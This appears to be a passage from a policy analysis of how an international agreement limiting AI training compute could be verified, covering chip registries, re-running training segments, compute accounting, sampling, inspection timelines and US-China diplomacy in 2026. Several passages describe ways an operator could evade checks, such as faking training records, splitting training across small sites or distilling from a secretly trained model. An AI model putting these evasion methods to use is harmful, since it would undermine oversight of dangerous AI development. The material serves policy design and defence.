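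Serial numbers alone are weak protection, since anyone can put a copied label on a broken chip. Engineers may be able to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences, but Ansari notes that this needs more research. Meanwhile, inspectors could seal servers after checking them, though an intact seal would not show how the chips inside had been used.

Limits on network speed could rule out some kinds of work. Chips used to train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips used to answer users' questions in text send out much less. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. The group could serve a finished model but would be inefficient at helping to train a large new one. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing any of the company's code.

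*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes both limits of this kind and continuous on-site checks. If the monitoring body could not confirm that chips were doing only permitted work, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off. Checking that chips are off is much easier than checking what they are running, but the shutdown would be very expensive for the owner.

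### Re-running part of a training run

For chips that stay on, the operator would have to declare what they were doing. Inspectors could test a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. This idea, known as proof-of-learning, relies on the fact that the same starting point, data and code should lead to nearly the same result. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a version for scientists who want to check one another's work. Adapted to an AI agreement, it would go as follows:

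1. The operator divides the run into segments of, say, 100 training steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of data and slightly adjust the model's weights.
2. For each segment, the operator saves the weights and other settings at the start, a list of the batches used, and the weights at the end.
3. The operator calculates a hash of these files, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters them. It combines the hashes into one and gives that to the inspectors, so it can't rewrite the files later without creating a mismatch.
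4. The inspectors pick segments using a random number that did not exist when the operator handed over the hash. The operator therefore could not know which segments to prepare.
5. The operator supplies the files for those segments. The inspectors check them against the hash, load the starting weights and run the 100 steps again with the same data.
6. The inspectors compare their final weights with the operator's. A small gap, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment, supports the declaration. A large one suggests that the operator used different data or never ran the segment.

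Checking a small random sample of a run can be enough to find invented segments. Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and the operator invented 5% of them. Checking 59 at random would give a 95% chance of including at least one invented segment (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05) and would require repeating about 0.6% of the work. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, 1,000 chips that each did 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second could repeat that sample in less than two days.

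An honest operator will not always get an exact match. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that the same calculation can give slightly different numbers on different hardware, or even on the same chip if the steps run in a different order. Inspectors would have to allow enough difference to avoid accusing honest operators, but not so much that a cheat could go undetected. Baker and colleagues report that the random differences in some experiments were small compared with the signs of cheating, but those tests did not cover every kind of training.

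An operator could also try to make a false record that passes the test. For example, it could hide finished weights in the training data and write code that copies them into the model, so that a re-run would produce the declared result without any training. Inspectors could check the code for this. They could also require a random starting point and a random order for the data, which would defeat several other tricks. A random order does not suit reinforcement learning in which the model generates new data as it trains.

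The inspectors would also need somewhere to run the test. The files contain the model's weights, which the operator would not want to send abroad. Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster that both sides protect. The inspectors would supply and guard the computers, while the host would control the room around them and limit what information could leave, perhaps to a single "pass" or "fail". Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order", which seems fair given the involvement of American and Chinese intelligence agencies.

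Cryptography might eventually make the shared cluster unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove they did a calculation correctly without revealing its contents. But *OVIG* (2026), another paper on checking training, reports that such proofs still require too much computation for routine use with large models.

### Accounting for the remaining hours

Re-running can show that a declared run took place, but it can't find a run that the operator left out. Inspectors would therefore need to check that the declared work explains nearly all the time the chips were active. One method that Baker and colleagues describe uses this formula:

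chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. It can range from below 1% to about 90%, so inspectors would assume a high figure to avoid leaving room for secret work.

Suppose 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator achieves 40% utilization and declares all of the work, about 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the inspectors assume 50% utilization, the declared work would account for only 5.76 million chip-hours. The other 1.44 million would be enough for an undeclared run of about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

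That gap is 20%, compared with a standard uncertainty of about 1% in a reprocessing plant's plutonium accounts. Inspectors could narrow the gap by helping the operator run its chips more efficiently, or by comparing the chips' power use over time with what the declared work should need. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors outside the chip will leave some error, so these methods would suit an agreement that would still work if a small share of compute went undeclared.

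Software can also guess the type of work from power use and network traffic. In tests that Ansari cites, such programs identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The operators in those tests weren't trying to disguise training as other work, but a government might.

Recording the traffic itself would provide better evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster, using equipment outside the chips. Inspectors could later compare the record with the declared work. Unlike a visit, the record would cover the weeks when no inspector was there.

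A meter inside each chip could count its operations directly. The H100 already has counters for this, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and software can access them. A secure version would need new hardware that could withstand tampering by an owner with its own laboratory. Ansari thinks even a powerful government couldn't alter thousands of chips one by one. The greater danger is that someone could add a hidden flaw during design or manufacturing, which would affect every chip in a production run.

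### How ready the methods are

Ansari rates 20 methods on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means working systems or prototypes exist, and "near-term" means the method needs engineering but no basic research. "Requires R&D" means the method is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means it is only a concept. The table combines these ratings with assessments from two other papers.

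| Method | Readiness | Assessed by |
|---|---|---|
| Trade records | Currently deployable | Ansari |
| Satellite images | Reliable above about 10 MW | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI work | Ansari |
| Whistleblower programs | Ready to use, but effectiveness unclear | Baker and colleagues |
| On-site inspection | Currently deployable | Ansari |
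| Registry of chips | Near-term | Ansari |
| Cameras | Already standard in data centers, but only a supplement to other checks | Baker and colleagues |
| Software that identifies workloads | Currently deployable with cooperative operators; near-term with others | Ansari |
| Network limits | Near-term on outside equipment; speculative on the chip | Ansari |
| Power sensors and traffic recorders | Probably evadable without much more research | Baker and colleagues |
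| Re-running training | Requires R&D | Ansari |
| Meters inside chips | Requires R&D | Ansari |

The methods that are ready can locate chips and large buildings, but most of those that would show what the chips computed need more work. This is a serious problem for any agreement that limits training and not just the number of chips. Ansari cites an estimate that built-in controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Among the experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, optimists thought hardware checks between rival states could be in production in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought they were impossible.

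An agreement signed in the next few years would therefore depend heavily on inspectors. Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. But governments would have to grant the most intrusive access at the beginning, when they trusted each other least.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose a data center declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 are missing. The inspectors choose serial numbers at random from the declared list and go to the place where each chip should be. Each check has a 99% chance of finding a chip that is there, so the chance that 300 checks all miss the problem is

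0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. If only 100 chips are missing, they need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. The IAEA's sampling formula gives nearly the same numbers.

Inspectors must draw the sample from the list rather than from the chips in the room, because checking only the chips present can't show that one is missing. The calculation also holds only if the operator can't predict the sample, move chips during the visit or pass off a fake as real. If each check took ten minutes, 300 checks would take 50 hours of work, which five teams could finish in a ten-hour day. The same teams would need ten such days for 3,000 checks.

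Taking a few chips from each of many data centers would not help a government avoid detection. If it removed 100 chips from each of 100 data centers that held 100,000 chips apiece, 0.1% of the chips would be missing at every site. About 3,000 random checks nationwide, or 30 per site, would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips that are missing and hardly at all on the total number of chips.

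Checking chips against a declared list can't reveal undeclared sites, because the chips there were never on the list. To find a secret data center, monitors would have to compare the declared total with production and sales records. If factories had shipped 120,000 chips to a country that declared 100,000, the country would have to account for the other 20,000.

### How long a violation takes

Inspectors also have to work quickly enough. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If an agreement instead banned runs of that size, 10,000 chips working at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would reach the limit in

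10²⁵ / (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 29 days

With 100,000 chips, it would take about 3 days.

The UN panel on North Korea normally reported twice a year. In the six months between reports, 10,000 chips could complete six of these runs at 29 days each, and 100,000 chips could complete about 60 at 3 days each. Monthly inspections, like the IAEA's goal for highly enriched uranium, would nearly always overlap with a 29-day run but would have only about a one in ten chance of overlapping with a 3-day run. An OPCW-style challenge inspection could also miss a 3-day run, because it gives five days of warning.

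Inspectors could still discover the training run afterwards if instruments had kept a record. But late discovery is worse for AI than for nuclear material. Inspectors can put recovered plutonium back under seal, whereas the owner of a finished model can copy it elsewhere within hours. The instruments would have to raise an alarm during the run for anyone to stop a large cluster in time.

These times assume that the chips never stop and have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is close to that of an H100. Newer chips are faster. Baker and colleagues say developers commonly achieve about 50% utilization in training, which would cut 29 days to 23. The choice of threshold matters far more, because the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

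| Limit on a training run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

A low limit covers more of the models that might be dangerous but leaves inspectors almost no time to catch a large cluster that breaks it. Raising the limit enough gives them plenty of time but permits much larger models.

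Distributed training makes the search harder because the chips no longer have to be in one place. A government could put 500 chips in each of 20 ordinary-looking buildings. Each building would use about 0.5 MW, well below what satellites can reliably spot, but together they would hold 10,000 chips. If slow connections between the buildings halved the chips' efficiency, the chips would still perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 58 days.

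Ansari reports that startups have used ordinary internet connections to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents. This method has not yet been proven for the largest models, and it is unclear whether it can keep up with the best centralized training. But one of these projects, INTELLECT-1, exchanged data between sites only once every 38 minutes, so limits on network speed may gradually stop working. Tracking the chips themselves would still help, because the registry would cover them whichever building they are in.

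Developers can also stay under a training limit by using compute in other ways. Fine-tuning a finished model usually takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it. A developer could train a large model in secret, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that complies with the limit. A model can also perform better if it gets more compute when answering questions, and a rule about training would not cover that.

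Better algorithms weaken the limit even if nobody cheats. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later, and 1,000 chips could train it in about a month. Those chips would use about 1 MW and need the same cooling equipment as a hospital. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that any agreement could permanently prevent a particular ability from spreading. They see monitoring as a way to watch the most advanced models and give governments time to prepare defenses.

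## Which body for which task under an AI agreement

Published designs for an AI agreement disagree most about when inspectors should enter data centers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would put inspectors there from the start. It aims to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades.

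The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. These limits are low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the draft's estimate, so repeating that run would be illegal.

Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10²². The rule therefore protects the 10²⁴ limit well, but an owner with 16 H100s could cross the 10²² limit unnoticed.

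The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement, and other countries could join later. A technical body would coordinate the checks, and both governments would also keep doing their own checks. Inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips at first, then visit less often once engineers had built tamper-resistant controls into the hardware.

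In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, University of Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would develop in five phases. Governments would start by testing advanced models, then build up their network of national AI safety institutes, agree on safeguards at summits, and monitor compliance. They would try out audits and inspections of data centers only in the fifth phase. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the agency would check that the national rules were adequate.

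To reward countries for taking part, Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which only countries with certified rules could import advanced chips. The agreement would begin with a registry and a unique ID for every chip, then add custody records and random audits.

The draft agreement's schedule suits the technology better, because most tools for checking a training run remotely are not ready. Belfield's schedule would be easier to accept politically, since governments could begin with tests that require no foreigners on site. But if they also limited training during his early phases, they would have to rely mostly on intelligence gathering and trust to verify compliance. The draft concedes that the political will for its plan does not exist, and it describes a staged version that starts with transparency measures. The two designs may therefore begin in much the same way, but they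 differ on whether binding limits can come before inspectors.

Belfield's reward would also work better on some countries than others. A country that imports all its AI chips has good reason to accept the agency's terms, but nobody could cut off the United States' supply, and China is trying to make its own chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip it could buy under license. He also thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, so the reward may be worth something to Beijing for a while.

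Neither design is built around a panel of experts like the one on North Korea. No government or researcher cited here has proposed such a panel for AI, so the case for one below is inferred from what UN panels have done. Three hypothetical violations show where a panel would help and where an inspectorate or a coalition would do better.

### Chips smuggled through a third country

Suppose a distributor in Southeast Asia imports 20,000 AI chips for a registered data center and secretly sends 2,000 of them to a buyer in China.

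A coalition led by the United States would probably notice first, because American suppliers already report to Washington on many such sales. If the chips had to answer timed location checks, officials could learn within days that some had moved, but if officials relied on paperwork, it could take years, as it did with Cadence's sales to a Chinese military university. China could not block the finding, and Washington could cut off the distributor without asking anyone. But other governments might see the case as the United States enforcing its own trade policy.

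Inspectors at the data center would learn that chips were missing but not where they had gone. If a tenth of the chips were missing, checking 30 serial numbers drawn at random from the registry would give them about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. They might have to wait months for their next visit, although a host country that wanted more chips would have a strong reason to let them in.

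A panel would be even slower and might take half a year to publish. But it could find out who had paid and who owned the front companies, which a serial number or location check would not reveal.

The panel would first need a rule to enforce. China would not vote in the Security Council for a panel to police American export controls against Chinese companies. China might accept a rule against moving any registered chip without notice, whatever its origin or buyer, because that rule would bind American companies too. Even then, China could use its seat on a sanctions committee to block any action on the panel's report.

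### A forbidden run in a declared data center

Suppose a company registers 10,000 chips for answering customers' questions but uses them for a training run above the draft agreement's limit. The run would take about three days.

The trade evidence that helped with smuggling is useless here because every chip is where it should be. Satellites would show the same building using about the same power. A panel would learn of the training run only if an employee told it, and the model would be finished long before the panel's next report. A coalition's intelligence agencies might intercept something sooner, but they could seldom publish their evidence.

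An inspectorate with instruments on the network could be alerted to a prohibited run within hours, and staff already at the site could investigate the same day. If it relied on monthly visits, it would probably miss the run. This kind of violation is the strongest argument for the continuous access in the draft agreement.

A national regulator could also detect the run. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to chips at random. A chip that responds late may be busy with an unreported run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. This would be a cheap check on a company acting alone, but it would be much less useful if the government had ordered the run, because the regulator would be reporting on its own government.

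The host government could refuse to let inspectors follow up the alarm, but it could not stop a board that decides by majority from finding a breach. The draft's Executive Council would be easier to block in its early years, when it would have two members and any split vote would be a tie. The accused government could then hold up a decision about itself unless the technical body could publish its findings without the council's approval.

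### An undeclared cluster in the United States or China

Suppose one of the two governments hides 50,000 chips in a building it describes as a warehouse. The chips would draw about 50 MW, and the cooling equipment should be visible from space.

If the AI data center were in China, American satellites might find it within weeks or months, but American officials would still have to persuade other governments that it was not a cryptocurrency mine or an ordinary server farm. If it were in the United States, no coalition led by Washington would look for it, so China would have to find it alone, and American allies would probably doubt whatever China published.

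An inspectorate would be most useful in that case. It could act on a tip from either government, send inspectors of other nationalities to the building, and report the same findings to every member. Even with five days' warning, as in an OPCW challenge inspection, the host could hardly remove 50,000 chips and a cooling plant without being seen by satellite. Inspectors could therefore probably confirm that the cluster existed, even if they never learned what it had computed.

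The host could still refuse, though every member would see that it had.

A UN panel would be nearly useless in this case, because the United States and China could each veto its creation or renewal in the Security Council. The members of an AI agreement could instead appoint a small team of investigators under the agreement itself. The team would have a panel's skills in tracing trade, but the Security Council would not control its mandate.

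The draft agreement anticipates this kind of suspicion even if nobody is cheating. It argues that voluntary registration would fail because each government would assume the other was hiding chips. It therefore combines intelligence, supply records, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, so no single method has to find everything.

### What a host would want to protect

After his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump gave a reason for secrecy when discussing AI cooperation in general. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The same reasoning applies to inspections, because a visitor can learn more from the country that is ahead.

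The leading country also has the most to lose if its rival cheats. If both agreed to a limit, the United States would want to know that China was not using it to catch up. Inspection would require giving up some secrecy in return for some assurance, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much inspectors would have to see.

The draft agreement lists leaks of sensitive information among its drawbacks. The most damaging leak would be the theft of a model's weights, because the thief would get the finished product. Security was already weak in September 2024, when Belfield reported that no AI company had reached the third level of a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organization. At that level, a company could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees.

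A company that cannot stop its own staff from stealing a model has even more reason to keep foreign inspectors out. But a few escorted visitors without access to the computers may add little to the risk from thousands of employees who have it. The first argument seems stronger for inspections that involve the model's weights, and the second for visits to count chips. Better security would help with both kinds of inspection, so companies may need to strengthen it before inspections start.

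Managed access, the OPCW's method of answering a question while hiding the rest, would have to work differently for each secret.

| Secret | Possible protection | What inspectors could still check |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No storage devices allowed in; host controls all outgoing data | Number of chips, seals and network speed |
| Training methods | Computers in a shared, sealed room that report only "pass" or "fail" | Whether a declared run matches the record |
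| Customers' identities | Code numbers in place of names, with the real names under seal | Whether the declared jobs account for the compute |
| Building security | Fixed routes and escorts; host takes the photographs | A random sample of serial numbers |

Hosts would also worry that an inspector's meter contained a listening device. Inspectors could bring two identical meters, let the host choose one to take apart, and install the other. They could not know in advance which meter the host would open.

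Military data centers are the hardest case. A government might insist on exempting them, and the size of a safe exemption depends on the training limit. Suppose each side could keep 5,000 chips away from inspectors. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would reach the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days, so the exemption would defeat the limit. They would need nearly 16 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. An agreement that restricted only the very largest runs could therefore leave each government some secret computing, which would make it easier for both to sign.

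### The diplomacy of late 2026

China has asked for a global AI organization and the United States has rejected one. At a 2025 summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, Xi proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set rules, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai. In 2026 Xi also called for "technological monitoring" and early warning of AI risks. None of these proposals includes admitting foreign inspectors, and an organization based in China could set standards for years without inspecting anything.

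In November 2026, Trump told the same group of leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. A day earlier, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had said that international frameworks were overdue.

Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly, though his position has shifted. Just before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026)). The two governments then set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the U.S. text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses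 "AI".

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before their release. Such talks resemble the first phase of Belfield's agency. The dialogue would give each side ideas about testing but no right to check what the other had built.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Some reports said they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, including BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). But Trump told NBC only that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good, at least at a minimum level, and that they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece, citing Reuters. The next day he told reporters that the two countries would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with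 Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. These accounts are evidence that the two countries share an interest in guardrails, but not that they have agreed on a set of them.

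The most specific result came from Bessent, who said the presidents had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military action. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be extremely difficult. Inspectors can count chips, but no evidence that a rival could safely examine would show whether an officer really considered a machine's advice before approving a strike. The promise is valuable as a statement of intent, but monitoring it would be a poor first task for an inspectorate.

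Meanwhile, the United States has kept expanding its own controls. It announced the rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump said afterwards that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would not let American companies build data centers abroad. If he does stop them from building abroad, more of the world's compute will be in the United States, where American export checks do not apply and only American officials or invited inspectors could inspect it.

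A small agreement between the two governments seems more likely than a global body, since Trump objects specifically to global regulation. But he also said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", which rules out limits like those in the draft agreement for now. The two governments could still start by using the incident channel to exchange lists of their largest data centers, say those above 100 MW, with each one's location and approximate number of chips. Satellites could check much of this information without any visits, and the lists would give future inspectors a baseline.

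### Matching tasks to bodies

No single body did well on all three violations. An agreement could divide the work as follows.

| Task | Best-suited body | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Warn of a serious AI incident | Direct channel between governments | A government that stays silent |
| Trace smuggled chips and payments | Small investigative team under the agreement, with export records from a coalition | Companies and governments that do not answer |
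| Count registered chips | Standing inspectorate | A host that refuses entry |
| Catch a forbidden run at a declared site | Standing inspectorate with permanent instruments, plus national regulators | A host that disconnects the instruments |
| Find undeclared clusters | National means of both sides | Small or well-hidden sites |
| Confirm a suspected cluster | Standing inspectorate with a right to enter undeclared sites | A host that refuses entry |
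| Name those responsible | Investigators inside the inspectorate | Missing records, or a mandate that omits it |
| Impose penalties | Members of the agreement, through chip supply and trade | American or Chinese refusal to take part |

This division of tasks would work only if the bodies were required to share information. For instance, the inspectorate would need production totals to know how many chips to look for, and the investigative team would need the serial numbers of chips that inspectors could not find.

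The agreement should let its monitoring body continue unless a large majority votes to close it. The body's funding needs the same protection, and one option is a yearly fee on registered chips. A budget the size of the OPCW's €83 million would come to about €4 per chip across the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips. The draft agreement puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or $31,000 each, so buyers would hardly notice the fee. A government could order its companies not to pay, but suppliers could collect the fee when they sell the chips.

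The voting rule should make inspections hard to stop. Suppose the agreement had a board of 15 governments and copied the OPCW's three-quarters rule. Stopping an inspection would take 12 votes, and the accuser and the accused could not vote, so the inspection would go ahead if two of the other 13 governments declined to stop it. China might fear a board full of American allies, and the United States might fear losing a vote at a body it largely paid for. Both might accept the arrangement more easily if the inspectors sent their factual reports to every member on a fixed date without a vote, and the board voted only on how to respond.

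The agreement should say from the start whom inspectors may name as responsible for a violation. In a rented data center, the owner of the building, the cloud company, the customer and a ministry behind the customer could all share responsibility. If inspectors could name only the owner, a government could run a forbidden project through a private tenant and let the owner take the consequences. Inspectors should also state how confident they are that each party they name is responsible.

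Finally, the agreement needs to say what happens if a host refuses to admit inspectors. The draft already requires owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot confirm, and the same rule could apply here. Outsiders could partly check the shutdown, because a site that normally draws 10 MW gives off much less heat when its chips are off. If the host also refused to switch off the chips, the other members could automatically suspend chip sales to it after a set number of days.

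Neither step could force the United States or China to open a building to inspection. The heaviest penalty either country could impose on the other would be to stop observing the limit, which would end the agreement. A timetable of smaller steps would give both governments several chances to settle a dispute before either abandoned the limit.
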